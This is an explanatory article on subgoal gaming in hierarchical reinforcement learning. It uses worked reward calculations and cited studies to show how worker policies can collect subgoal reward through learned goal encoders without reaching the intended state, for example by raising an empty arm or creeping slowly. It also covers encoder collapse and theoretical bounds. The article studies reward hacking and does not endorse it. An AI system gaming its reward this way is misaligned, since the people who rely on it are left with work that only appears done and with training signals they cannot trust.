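# Subgoal Gaming by Low-Level Policies Rewarded for Reaching Learned Goal Representations

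## Managers, workers and goals in a learned space

Subgoal gaming is a failure that can occur in hierarchical reinforcement learning, a set of machine-learning methods that divide an agent into levels. In the common two-level design, the upper level, or manager, sets a new subgoal every few time steps. The lower level, or worker, chooses the actions and earns a reward for bringing the world close to the current subgoal. In many of these systems, a neural network measures closeness, and its measure may leave out something the task depends on. The worker can then earn nearly all the available reward without bringing about the state the manager needed.

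Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, writes the return as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training shifts the robot's behaviour in whatever direction raises these rewards, and the robot has no separate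 access to the purpose behind them.

### Why designers split the agent

Long tasks are hard for a single policy. If an agent takes a thousand actions and receives one reward at the end, the learning algorithm has to determine which actions contributed to it, a problem called credit assignment. The agent also has to reach the reward at least once before it can learn from it, and random single actions rarely take it far from its starting point.

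Klissarov and colleagues argue that a hierarchy can ease both problems. A manager that decides only once in many steps may reduce hundreds of elementary steps to a handful of decisions, so credit can pass back along those decisions instead of along every action. They compare this to a researcher reviewing a failed experiment, who first asks about the choice of data processing or evaluation metric and looks for the errant keystroke only after finding the part that went wrong. Exploration also improves, because an agent that commits to a subgoal for a while moves coherently in one direction and sees more of its environment.

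Dividing a task between a manager and a worker also has drawbacks. A division that fits the environment badly can slow learning, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a good one sometimes takes more data and computation than solving the task directly. Murphy (2025) adds in *Reinforcement Learning* that each level of the hierarchy learns to meet its own local goal, so the whole agent may perform worse than the best single policy would. This can happen even when the worker does exactly what the subgoals require.

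### Feudal reinforcement learning

The manager-worker design goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992), which modelled its system on the chain of command in a feudal estate. The test problem was a maze with a barrier and a goal at an unknown location. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on down to single squares, and assigned a manager to each region at each level. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region, but only the lowest level moved the agent.

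The system followed two principles, information hiding and reward hiding. Under information hiding, each manager received information about the maze only at the resolution of its own decisions, and no level had access to the task its manager had been given from above. Under reward hiding, which has shaped most of the later work, a sub-manager earned its reward for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal did not serve the manager's own task, and it earned nothing for missing the subgoal even if its actions happened to satisfy the manager's goal.

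Dayan and Hinton had a practical reason for reward hiding. Early in training the top-level goal may never have been met, so a worker that learned only from success at the whole task would have nothing to learn from. With reward hiding, the worker can still become good at moving south or east, and those skills stay useful when the manager improves its orders. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower at first than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, because it used many actions on impossible or pointless orders. Later it learned much faster, and a similar pattern appeared when the goal was moved. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either system and advised care in interpreting the comparison.

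Unlike many later systems, the maze also let the program check whether an order had been fulfilled from the agent's actual location. An order to go south was fulfilled when the agent stood in the region to the south. Dayan and Hinton let a higher level learn from a move only if the lower levels had carried out their orders. A worker could still waste effort on a bad order, but it had little room to earn the reward without doing what the order said, because the designers had drawn the regions by hand and the reward depended on them directly.

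### The two-level loop

In modern versions, managers still set goals for workers, but the goals are points in a space of numbers instead of hand-drawn regions. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the two-level form whose notation the later sections use. Its encoder f is a function that turns a state s into a list of d numbers, called the state's code. Each code is a point in the goal space. The loop runs as follows.

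1. The manager observes the current state and picks a subgoal g, which is a point in the goal space.
2. For the next c steps, where c is a fixed number, the worker chooses actions on the basis of the current state and g.
3. After each action the environment moves to a new state s′. The encoder computes f(s′), and the worker earns the subgoal reward r = −D(f(s′), g), where D is a distance function.
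4. After c steps the manager picks a new subgoal. Its own training depends on the task reward that the environment paid out along the way.

Suppose the goal space has two dimensions, D is straight-line distance and the manager picks g = (3, 4). A state with the code (3, 1) is three units from g and gives the worker a reward of −3. A state with the code (3, 4) gives a reward of 0, the highest possible. The worker's training objective adds up these rewards over the c steps, with later steps discounted, so the worker does best by getting near g quickly and staying there.

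The formula contains no term for the task, so it is a continuous form of reward hiding. The reward depends on the state of the world only through f, so any two states with the same code earn the same reward for the same subgoal, however much they otherwise differ. In the 1992 maze, a designer chose which differences affected the reward, but here that depends on the encoder, which is itself trained in the systems relevant to this subject.

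Designs differ in whether the subgoal is a point or a direction of change. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) relaxed reward hiding by letting the worker keep the task reward alongside its reward for following the manager. But *S3* (2026), a paper about choosing subgoals that a worker can reach reliably, still describes current leading methods as rewarding the worker according to how close it gets to its assigned subgoal.

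### Why the goal space is learned

A designer could avoid the encoder by stating subgoals in measured variables. If a simulator reports a robot's position, the manager can set a target position, and the robot's distance from it can be measured in metres. Several well-known systems use these fixed state goals, including the 2018 algorithm HIRO, and they work well when the designer knows which variables matter and can measure them.

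Neither condition holds for camera images. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. If goals were images, the manager would have to produce an entire target picture every c steps, which Nachum and colleagues point out can be very difficult. Distance between raw pictures is also a poor guide to progress. A change in the lighting alters almost every pixel, while moving a key from a table into the robot's gripper alters only a few dozen, even though the key matters more for most tasks.

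An encoder that reduces each picture to a short code makes choosing subgoals manageable for the manager, and the code may keep what the task needs. But compression discards information, and Nachum and colleagues note that the loss may make the best policy impossible to express in terms of subgoals. They argue that a code should be judged by how good a policy one can build on it, rather than by how well one can reconstruct the original picture from it. If the task requires a key, for example, a code that keeps the walls, the floor and the robot's arm but omits the key will still produce a picture that looks nearly perfect, even though it lacks information the policy needs.

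Training the encoder jointly with the manager and the worker does not remove the problem. Nachum and colleagues describe that approach as appealing but often poor in practice, because the resulting goal space has no subgoals for some useful sub-tasks. For example, if no point in the space represents having the key, the manager cannot set getting the key as a subgoal.

### From reward hacking to subgoal gaming

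Subgoal gaming is a special case of reward hacking, which Dharna and colleagues define as an agent's discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". They divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, so behaviour that scores well does not serve the reward's intended purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge.

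A well-known example of a flawed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximise its score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race. On average, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

Another of their cases is closer to the present subject. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with rewards based on people's comparisons of short video clips filmed from a single viewpoint. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, and it earned approval without holding anything. The clips had lost information about depth, so a hand in front of the object looked the same as a hand around it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped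 the judges estimate depth.

An encoder can lose information in the same way. Subgoal gaming occurs when the worker scores well on the subgoal reward without producing the state of the world that the manager's task requires. For example, the task may be to get a mug onto a shelf with a robot arm. Because the arm fills most of the camera image, the code may mostly reflect the arm's position and hardly reflect the mug. The manager picks the code of a scene with the arm at the shelf and the mug on it. The worker can then earn almost the full reward by raising the empty arm to the shelf, and further training makes it better at doing so.

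Gaming here does not imply an intention to deceive. The worker maximises the quantity its designers gave it, but that quantity does not fully match the state it stands for. Under Dharna and colleagues' classification, this is a flawed reward signal, though no person wrote the flaw. The task reward may be entirely correct, since the environment rewards only a mug on the shelf. The error is in the reward that the agent computes with its own learned encoder.

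Subgoal gaming differs from reward hiding. Under reward hiding, a feudal worker that goes south as ordered earns its reward even if the goal lies north and the move does not help with the task. That worker did what it was told in the world, whereas a worker that games its subgoal earns the reward without carrying out the order.

### Telling gaming from other failures

Bista (2026) notes in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a bad outcome in a hierarchy may come from a manager that set a poor goal or from a worker that failed to execute a good one. Gaming adds a third possibility, in which the worker fails to execute the goal but the training signal records a success. The worker's subgoal reward, the state the world actually reached, and the return on the task are together enough to separate these cases.

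| Subgoal reward | State reached | Task return | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Wrong | Usually low | Subgoal gaming |
| Low | Usually wrong | Usually low | The worker has not learned, or it cannot reach the subgoal |
| High | Right | Low | The manager chose a bad subgoal |

A worker that games its subgoal reward earns a lot of it, so a low reward rules out gaming for that subgoal. Either the worker has not learned to reach the subgoal, or the subgoal is out of reach. An experimenter can separate these explanations by setting a subgoal that is known to be reachable, such as the code of a state that the agent has previously reached from the same starting point within c steps. If the worker still fails, it needs more training or a better learning algorithm. If it succeeds, the original subgoal was probably out of reach. Dayan and Hinton encountered unreachable subgoals in their maze,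 where a manager could order a search for the goal in a region that did not contain it, and they needed a time limit to end such attempts.

If the worker earns a high subgoal reward and reaches the right state but the return is low, this suggests a problem with the manager. The manager may have had too little training, or it may have learned from outdated experience. Klissarov and colleagues describe the second problem in systems that train both levels at once. As the worker changes, the same subgoal produces different behaviour, so the manager's stored experience no longer matches the current worker.

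The test requires measuring the state without the encoder. If the experimenter checks success by comparing f(s′) with g, the check repeats any mistake in the reward, and the empty arm passes. An independent check is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can read the mug's position directly. A real robot may need an extra sensor or a person watching. Bista's advice to log real task metrics separately from the training reward especially applies here.

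Calling a subgoal reward "high" also requires a standard of comparison. The maximum is 0, but a reward of −0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the codes of ordinary states lie. If a worker that stands still also earns −0.1, that reward doesn't show that the trained worker has achieved anything.

It is harder to judge whether the worker reached the state the manager needed. Nachum and colleagues suggest treating g as a label for a behaviour that the manager can call up, and only loosely as a place to reach. A manager might then learn that a certain code reliably makes the worker push a block to the left, even though the encoder assigns that code to a different scene. The resulting state doesn't match the subgoal, but the block moves and the return is high. It would be a stretch to call this gaming, since the worker produced the state that the task required. It is sensible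 to decide before the experiment which measured variables define success for a given subgoal, and to re-examine any case where the state seems wrong but the return is high.

Return alone cannot show whether a worker is gaming its reward. Suppose an agent with a learned goal space completes a task in 20 per cent of attempts and an otherwise identical agent with fixed state goals completes it in 80 per cent. Reward gaming could explain the gap, but a worker that could not learn from a reward that kept changing as the encoder trained would explain it equally well, as would a manager that could not find useful subgoals among the codes.

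## What the reward formulas allow a worker to do

The formula for the subgoal reward determines which states give high reward, even before an agent is trained. Small worked examples are therefore enough to find states where a worker would collect most of its reward without completing the manager's task.

### The arm and the cup

Suppose a robot arm is at height x and a cup is at height y. Both start at 0, and the manager's target state has both at 5, with the cup in the gripper. The encoder turns each state into the code (x, 0.1y), so the cup's height counts for a tenth as much as the arm's. The subgoal is the code of the target state, (5, 0.5), and the worker's reward is minus the straight-line distance from the current code to the subgoal.

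At the start, the code is (0, 0) and the distance to the goal is √(5² + 0.5²), or 5.02. If the worker raises the empty arm to 5, the code becomes (5, 0) and the distance falls to 0.5. This removes 90 per cent of the distance, although the cup is still on the table. Some systems pay a fixed reward once the distance falls to a threshold. If that threshold is 0.5, raising the empty arm earns the full reward.

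How close the worker can get to the goal by raising its empty arm depends on the weight the code gives the cup. With equal weights, the code is (x, y) and the starting distance is 7.07. Raising the empty arm reduces the distance to 5, a cut of only 29 per cent. With a weight of 0 on the cup, raising the empty arm reduces the distance to exactly 0, and nothing the worker does with the cup can change its reward.

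At a weight of 0.1, lifting the cup with the arm still gives the best final state, since the distance is then 0. But the worker's objective is the sum of rewards over all steps, and leaving the cup behind may score better in the time available. Suppose the manager sets a new subgoal every ten steps, the arm moves one unit per step and gripping the cup takes one step. Without discounting, a worker that raises the arm straight away collects a total of −13.3, while one that grips the cup first and then lifts both collects −15.1. Gripping keeps the worker at the starting distance for one step, and having the cup in place saves only 0.5 per step once both are raised. Better training would then make the worker more reliable at leaving the cup behind. With equal weights, lifting the cup scores much better, with a total of −21.2 against −52.7 for leaving it. Lifting the cup also scores better at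 a weight of 0.1 if the interval is at least fourteen steps.

An encoder trained to reconstruct images may give the cup this little weight, though no designer would choose to, for the same reason that it can omit a small key. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes the penalty for neglecting a small but important part of the state as "almost negligible" when every pixel counts equally towards the error. *TaskSense* (2026), which proposes filtering images before they reach the encoder, describes a substantial loss of performance when the relevant objects occupy a small part of the image.

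Measured variables also have weights. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, points out that plain distance between states includes useless features and doesn't weight the others correctly. If a designer records the arm's height in decimetres and the cup's in metres, the result is the code (x, 0.1y). The designer can see and change the units, but the weights inside a neural network are much harder to find.

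*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics experiment similar to the example of the arm and the cup. The reward, learned from videos of completed tasks, was minus the distance between the code of the current scene and the average code of the videos' final frames. The robot's own body had a weight of zero in this reward, because its motion can dominate the visual change, while success often depends on the relations between objects.

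To test the effect, the experimenters took recordings of successful and failed attempts to put shoes in a box and divided the average total reward of the successes by that of the failures. All the rewards are negative, so a lower ratio means a clearer separation between successes and failures. The ratio was 0.76 with the robot in the code and 0.63 without it. An older method that learned from raw pixels had a ratio of 0.90. This rose to 1.76 when the experimenters changed the colours of the scene, which means failed attempts then received more reward on average than successful ones.

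Masking the robot did not make the distance reward sufficient. Protopapa and colleagues note that several states can lie close to the goal in the learned space and still fail the task's success condition. Policies trained on distance alone opened the box in 86.4 per cent of attempts, but placed the first shoe in only 2.5 per cent and never placed the second. When the experimenters added a bonus from a classifier trained to recognise finished states, success on the three steps rose to 98.8, 98.8 and 95.0 per cent. The robot could evidently place the shoes once the reward separated finished states from nearly finished ones. The earlier failures look a lot like gaming, but the comparison does not report the distance reward that the failing policies earned, and a low one would rule gaming out.

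### States and goals that share a code

A cup with a weight of 0 is a case of aliasing, because the scene with the cup on the table and the scene with the cup in the gripper have the same code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of this problem for language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that any compressed measure of success sorts behaviours into equivalence classes, groups whose members all get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may fall into the same class. Training then favours whichever member is easiest to produce, which for the robot means leaving the gripper empty.

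Aliasing can also come from training the encoder for a different purpose. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on the number line, where an agent can step one unit left or right. If the agent stands at 7, goals at 6 and 8 are each one step away, so an encoder that records only the distance to the goal gives both of them the code 1. This code is enough to predict the position's value exactly, meaning the return the agent can expect from there, because the value depends only on distance. But the worker can't determine from it which way to step. A worker rewarded only for moving a distance of 1 would get the full reward for stepping to 6 when the manager's goal was 8.

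Hyeon and colleagues prove that a code can preserve all the information needed to predict values and still merge goals that require different actions. They also tested workers on moving cubes with a robot arm, using correct subgoals from a perfect planner to rule out manager errors. Workers whose goal code came from value prediction succeeded much less often than workers whose code was trained together with their policy, even though the value estimates rose reliably along the path to the goal. These workers learned from recorded data by imitating actions that increased the estimated value, and their reward did not depend on distance in the goal space. The result is good evidence that learned goal codes merge goals in practice, but the workers failed because they lacked information, not because they were gaming a reward.

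### Paying for direction

In FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets et al., 2017), a subgoal is a direction in which the code should change, and the worker's reward depends on whether the code has moved that way.

The two levels share a convolutional network that turns each frame of a game into a list of features. The manager uses these features to compute its own code of the state, f(s). A recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, takes in this code and outputs a goal vector g of length 1. The system adds up the goals from the most recent steps and reduces the sum to 16 numbers. The worker has its own recurrent network, which produces 16 numbers for each available action. The better an action's numbers match those of the goal, the more likely the worker is to choose it. The step that reduces the goals has no constant term, so the goals always affect the worker's choices, but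 whether its behaviour fulfils them depends on the reward.

The reward uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. At step t, the worker's reward for following goals is

r = (1/c) × the sum, for i = 1 to c, of cos(f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₋ᵢ), gₜ₋ᵢ)

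The experiments used c = 10. For each of the last ten steps, the formula compares the code's displacement since that step with the goal set at that step.

Suppose the goal is (1, 0). A displacement of (0.01, 0) has a cosine of 0.01/0.01, or 1, and a displacement of (10, 0) has a cosine of 10/10, also 1, so the worker gets the same reward for both even though the second is a thousand times longer. A displacement of (10, 1) has a cosine of 0.995, so a worker that moves far but slightly off course gets less reward than one that barely moves in exactly the right direction.

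A single small movement isn't enough to keep earning reward, because the formula compares the worker's current state with its recent ones. Once the worker stops, the displacements shrink to zero, and so does the reward. Moving slowly and steadily does keep earning reward, and can earn more than moving at a normal pace. For example, the goal direction might correspond to walking east along a corridor 10 units long, with the manager repeatedly setting east as the goal. A worker that walks one unit per step reaches the end wall after ten steps, and ten steps later its reward for following goals has fallen to zero. A worker that moves 0.01 units per step can collect the full reward for a thousand steps.

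Vezhnevets and colleagues had good reasons for using directions as goals. A worker can shift the code in some direction more reliably than it can move the code to an arbitrary point, and the same directional goal can be useful in many places. Their example is swimming up for air in the submarine game Seaquest. Their worker also earned the game's own reward, so it did not depend on the cosine reward alone.

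The manager's training does little to discourage creeping. Its update also uses cosine similarity, comparing the goal with the direction in which the code moved over c steps, so it ignores the length of the move. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify this update by assuming that the worker's displacements scatter around the goal direction, an assumption that a creeping worker satisfies perfectly. If creeping leads to poor returns, the manager will become less likely to set the goals it was setting at the time, but the worker will still receive the full reward for creeping towards the next ones.

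### Paying for angle

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) encountered a related problem when designing Director, the hierarchical agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Director's subgoals are points, but a cosine can also be used to compare points if each is treated as an arrow from the origin of the goal space.

Director uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. The world model compresses the history of images into a code of 1,024 numbers, and it trains by reconstructing the images and predicting the task reward. Choosing 1,024 numbers at once would be hard for the manager, so a second network compresses each code into eight choices with eight options each. Every eight steps, the manager makes these eight choices, and a decoder expands them into a 1,024-number goal. The worker receives the current code and the goal, and in the standard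 version it earns reward only for matching the code to the goal. The manager and worker both train on sequences that the world model generates.

Hafner and colleagues report that an ordinary cosine reward, which divides by the length of the state's code, encourages the worker to stay near the origin, where a small movement can achieve any goal. For example, turning the code from (10, 0) to (0, 10) requires a movement of 14.1 units, while the same turn from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1) requires only 0.14. Waiting near the origin is therefore useful if the manager will soon change the goal. Hafner and colleagues give this incentive as the reason for their design but don't show an experiment in which a worker stays near the origin.

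Their remedy is the max-cosine reward. It divides both vectors by m, the longer of the two lengths:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m = max(|g|, |s|)

This equals the cosine multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer one. Take g = (10, 0) and s = (0.1, 0). The vectors point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1, but m is 10 and the max-cosine reward is only 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. The reward is 0.5 both at s = (5, 0) and at s = (20, 0), where the worker has gone too far. Only s = g gives the full reward of 1, so a worker that waits near the origin no longer earns a high reward.

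The max-cosine reward does not stop a worker from ignoring the cup. The table shows what a worker earns in the earlier example if it raises the empty arm to 5 and ignores the cup. The best possible score is 1 for both cosine formulas.

| Weight on the cup | Distance removed | Cosine of the displacement | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.995 | 0.99 |
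| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

When the encoder gives the cup a weight of 0.1, the empty arm earns 99 per cent of the maximum reward under Director's formula. Changing the formula can close gaps that the formula creates, such as ignoring length, but it can't change the cup's weight, which the encoder sets.

### Collapse to a constant

The examples so far treat the encoder as fixed. If it keeps training alongside the worker, its training objective also matters. If a designer trained it to raise the worker's reward, −D(f(s′), g), where g is the code of the wanted state, the easiest way to do so would be to shrink the whole goal space. Multiplying every code in the arm-and-cup example by 0.01 cuts the starting distance from 5.02 to 0.05, so the reward rises although neither the arm nor the cup has moved. With a success threshold of 0.5, the starting scene would count as a success.

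In the extreme case, the encoder maps every state to a single point b. The wanted state is then also encoded as b, so the reward is 0, its maximum, in every state. If the manager can choose any g, the reward is −D(b, g), which depends on the manager's choice but not on the worker's actions.

Other training objectives have the same flaw. Murphy describes encoders that learn by predicting their own next code, a task that becomes trivial if every code is the same. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prove a similar result for successor features, which summarise the features an agent can expect to meet in future. The standard training error compares φ + γψ with ψ, where φ is the features of the next state, ψ is the expected sum of future features and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, setting φ to 1 and ψ to 10 everywhere gives 1 + 9 − 10 =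 0, so the error is zero even though the features contain no information about the state. Chua and colleagues also observed this in a two-room grid world, where the average cosine similarity between pairs of learned codes rose towards 1 and the agent performed poorly.

### Blocking one gradient

In FeUdal Networks, the worker's reward enters training as a plain number, so it doesn't push the encoder towards collapse. The risk comes from the manager's update, which is proportional to

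A × ∇ cos(f(sₜ₊ᶜ) − f(sₜ), gₜ)

A is the advantage, the amount by which the return exceeded the manager's estimate. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase the quantity that follows. When the return exceeds the estimate, the update therefore raises the cosine between the goal and the direction in which the code moved.

Training can raise the cosine in two ways, because the parameters determine both the goal and the code. Suppose the agent had a good result after the code moved by (0, 3), while the goal was (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0. Training could turn the goal towards (0, 1), so that the manager sets this movement as the goal next time. Or it could change the encoder so that the same movement is encoded as (3, 0). The original goal would then appear to have been right, and the manager would have learned nothing about which goals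 to set.

Vezhnevets and colleagues block the second route with a stop-gradient. When they compute the gradient of the cosine, they treat the codes as fixed numbers, even though the codes depend on the parameters. They say this avoids "trivial solutions" but don't list them.

Blocking the gradient also removes a source of guidance for the encoder. The encoder still learns by helping produce the manager's goals, but this update doesn't require a direction in the goal space to correspond to a useful change in the world. Nachum and colleagues therefore describe a goal space trained end to end in this way as under-determined.

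Stop-gradients are common in systems that predict their own codes. Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, studied networks that predict the code of the next patch of an image. He proves that a constant code achieves the best possible score with or without the stop-gradient, which changes only the path that training takes. In his experiments, the stop-gradient still helped keep the codes varied. Removing it reduced their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, from 17.1 to 4.0 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 21.0 to 2.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

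The collapsed networks had better training scores, with both reaching a perfect −1.000 while the healthy ones reached −0.926 and −0.958. The accuracy of a simple classifier using the network's internal states fell from 87.3 to 60.0 per cent on the digits but did not fall on the photographs. Hong ran small networks briefly with a single random seed, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, the results show that neither a good training score nor one successful classifier rules out a badly shrunken representation.

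Proofs that a stop-gradient prevents collapse depend on further conditions. One condition, identified in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is that the part of the network that predicts the next code must learn faster than the encoder. In that paper's experiments, removing either the fast predictor or the stop-gradient led to collapse. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that a stop-gradient avoids collapse in linear models, and *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Training a manager, a worker and an encoder together in a deep network differs greatly from all of these settings.

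### Training the encoder to tell goals apart

Another protection is to give the encoder an objective that a constant code cannot satisfy. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) does this in DISCERN, an agent with a worker but no manager. The worker sees a goal image and acts for a fixed number of steps. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the codes of the final state and the goal, with negative values set to zero.

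A constant code would give this worker a reward of 1 every time. But the encoder is trained on a separate task, identifying the true goal among a set of decoys from the final state. With nine decoys, a constant code assigns the true goal a probability of one in ten. That probability rises above 99.9 per cent if the final state has the same code as the goal and that code is at right angles to every decoy's. The encoder's training therefore strongly favours keeping states apart, even though collapse would raise the worker's reward.

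The protection covers only differences that help to identify the goal. Warde-Farley and colleagues intend the reward to reflect the parts of the environment that the agent can control, but early in training a worker may not control the cup. If it always leaves the cup on the table, the cup's final position doesn't help to identify the goal, so the encoder can ignore it. The worker then gets no extra reward for learning to lift the cup. In principle this could continue indefinitely, with the encoder distinguishing arm positions well and the worker never touching the cup.

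### Full and partial collapse

Unlike partial collapse, complete collapse of the encoder gives every action the same reward, so training doesn't reinforce any action over another. The worker doesn't improve, and it behaves much as it would have without training. Its reward may be high even when it is in the wrong state, which looks like subgoal gaming, but a worker that acts at random earns the same reward.

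Partial collapse removes some differences between states from the code and leaves others. An encoder might keep information about the arm but lose information about the cup, or keep only features that change slowly. The reward still varies with the worker's actions, so the worker can learn, and its rising reward looks like progress. A code reduced from 21 directions of variation to two may still be enough to train a competent worker, but the worker will be competent only at controlling what those two directions represent.

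### Available rewards and learned behaviour

A derivation can show that a reward is available for the wrong behaviour, but not how often trained workers learn that behaviour. Training may never reach the exploit if the agent can't carry it out. For example, creeping along a corridor at a hundredth of normal speed takes fine control, which an agent in a game with coarse movements may lack. The environment can also tie the important variable to the easy one, for instance if the cup is already fixed in the gripper.

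Hafner and colleagues compared the max-cosine reward with two alternatives, and their results are a reason not to rank reward formulas by their flaws. The plain product g · s performed well across tasks, even though it rewards the worker for overshooting: with g = (10, 0), stopping at the goal gives a reward of 100 and going on to (20, 0) gives 200. The negative straight-line distance did substantially worse, although it is safer on paper because its only maximum is the goal itself.

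Their suggested explanation is that a product lets the manager set some coordinates of the goal to zero, so the worker doesn't have to match them. With g = (10, 0), the states (10, 0) and (10, 7) earn the same product, but the distance reward is 7 lower for the second state. This has the same effect as giving the cup a weight of 0, except that here the manager can choose what to leave out. Ignoring part of the state helps when that part is irrelevant but permits gaming when it is the cup, and the formula is the same in both cases. Finding out how often workers exploit this requires training them and measuring where the cup ends up.

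## What has been proved about the cost of a learned goal space

When a worker earns its subgoal reward in the wrong state, the manager may lose a lot of return or none, depending on what it can still achieve with the goals it can send. Murphy notes that FeUdal Networks have no guarantee that the learned goal space leads to optimal behaviour. Nachum and colleagues gave such a guarantee for a different encoder. They derived an upper bound on the return that a hierarchy loses by working through the encoder, and turned the bound into a training target, the near-optimal representation objective.

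### From goals to behaviours

Nachum and colleagues treat a goal as a way of selecting a behaviour, which is a rule π for choosing actions over the next c steps. They write the map from the current state s and goal g to the worker's behaviour as π = Ψ(s, g). Training the worker normally produces Ψ. If the worker is perfectly trained, Ψ(s, g) is the behaviour that earns the most subgoal reward over the c steps. The encoder f affects Ψ only through that reward.

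To measure what the encoder costs, they compare two ideal managers. One can call up any behaviour in a set Π directly. The other has to send goals, so it can call up only the behaviours that Ψ produces for some goal. The sub-optimality of Ψ is the largest gap between their expected returns over all starting states:

SubOpt(Ψ) = sup over s of [V*(s) − V_hier(s)]

V* is the first manager's expected return, and V_hier is the second's. "Sup" (supremum) here means the largest value. The definition uses the task return but not the distance between f(s′) and g.

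### Recovering the effect of every action

Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, in which the manager sets a goal at every step (c = 1) and the worker answers with a single action. For each state s and action a, an auxiliary function φ(s, a) proposes a goal that should have the same effect as a. The worker may respond to that goal with some other action. The theorem compares the next states that the two actions lead to, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The distance is 0 if the actions have identical effects and 1 if they never lead to the same state. If it is at most ε for every state and action, then

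SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε, where C = 2γR_max / (1 − γ)²

and R_max is the largest absolute reward that the environment pays in one step.

The proof starts with the manager that can call up any action and replaces each call with the goal given by φ. Each replacement has a probability of at most ε of misdirecting the agent. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which a misdirected agent never gets back on course and does as badly as possible from then on. The repeated risk of misdirection and the worst-case loss that follows each contribute a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

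### A condition on the encoder

Nobody can train Ψ directly to satisfy Theorem 1, so Claim 2 replaces its condition with one on the encoder. Together, f and φ define a prediction of the next state:

K(s′ | s, a) ∝ ρ(s′) exp(−D(f(s′), φ(s, a)))

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of s′ in some reference distribution, such as the agent's stored experience. The prediction favours states whose codes lie close to φ(s, a), so φ now serves as both a forecast of the next code and the goal the manager sends. The prediction's error is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true next-state distribution, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as K assigns less probability to what actually happens. The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. If it is at most ε²/8 for every state and action, and the worker's reward has two extra terms, the loss is again at most Cε.

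The encoder that gave the cup a weight of 0.1 fails this condition badly. Suppose an action reliably lifts the cup with the arm, giving the code (5, 0.5), and the only other possible outcome is the empty raised arm, with the code (5, 0). If both outcomes are equally common under ρ and φ predicts the right code, K gives the true outcome a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. The divergence is 0.47 nats.

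### How small the error has to be

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, C is 2 × 0.99/0.01², or 19,800. The return always lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. Once ε exceeds about 0.01, the theorem's bound on the loss is 200 or more, so it provides no information.

Theorem 3 and Claim 4 extend the results to managers that set a goal every c steps. The comparison now covers the states at each of the c steps, and ε limits a weighted average of the differences. Step k has weight γᵏ⁻¹, except that the last step counts for a further 1/(1 − γ) times as much, because everything afterwards depends on where the agent ends up. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for any c, which gives

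C = 2γR_max / ((1 − γᶜ)(1 − γ))

| | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant C | 19,800 | about 2,070 |
| Largest possible loss | 200 | 200 |
| ε at which the bound reaches that loss | 0.010 | 0.097 |
| KL divergence allowed at that ε (ε²/8) | 0.000013 nats | 0.0012 nats |

The guarantee becomes empty once roughly one step in a hundred is misdirected, even at c = 10, where the condition looks almost ten times looser. The agent then has ten chances to go wrong, and the last step carries 91 per cent of the total weight, so ε mostly measures where the agent stands after ten steps. An agent that goes astray with a probability of 1 per cent at each step has a 9.6 per cent probability of having done so by the tenth step, which is close to the limit the condition sets.

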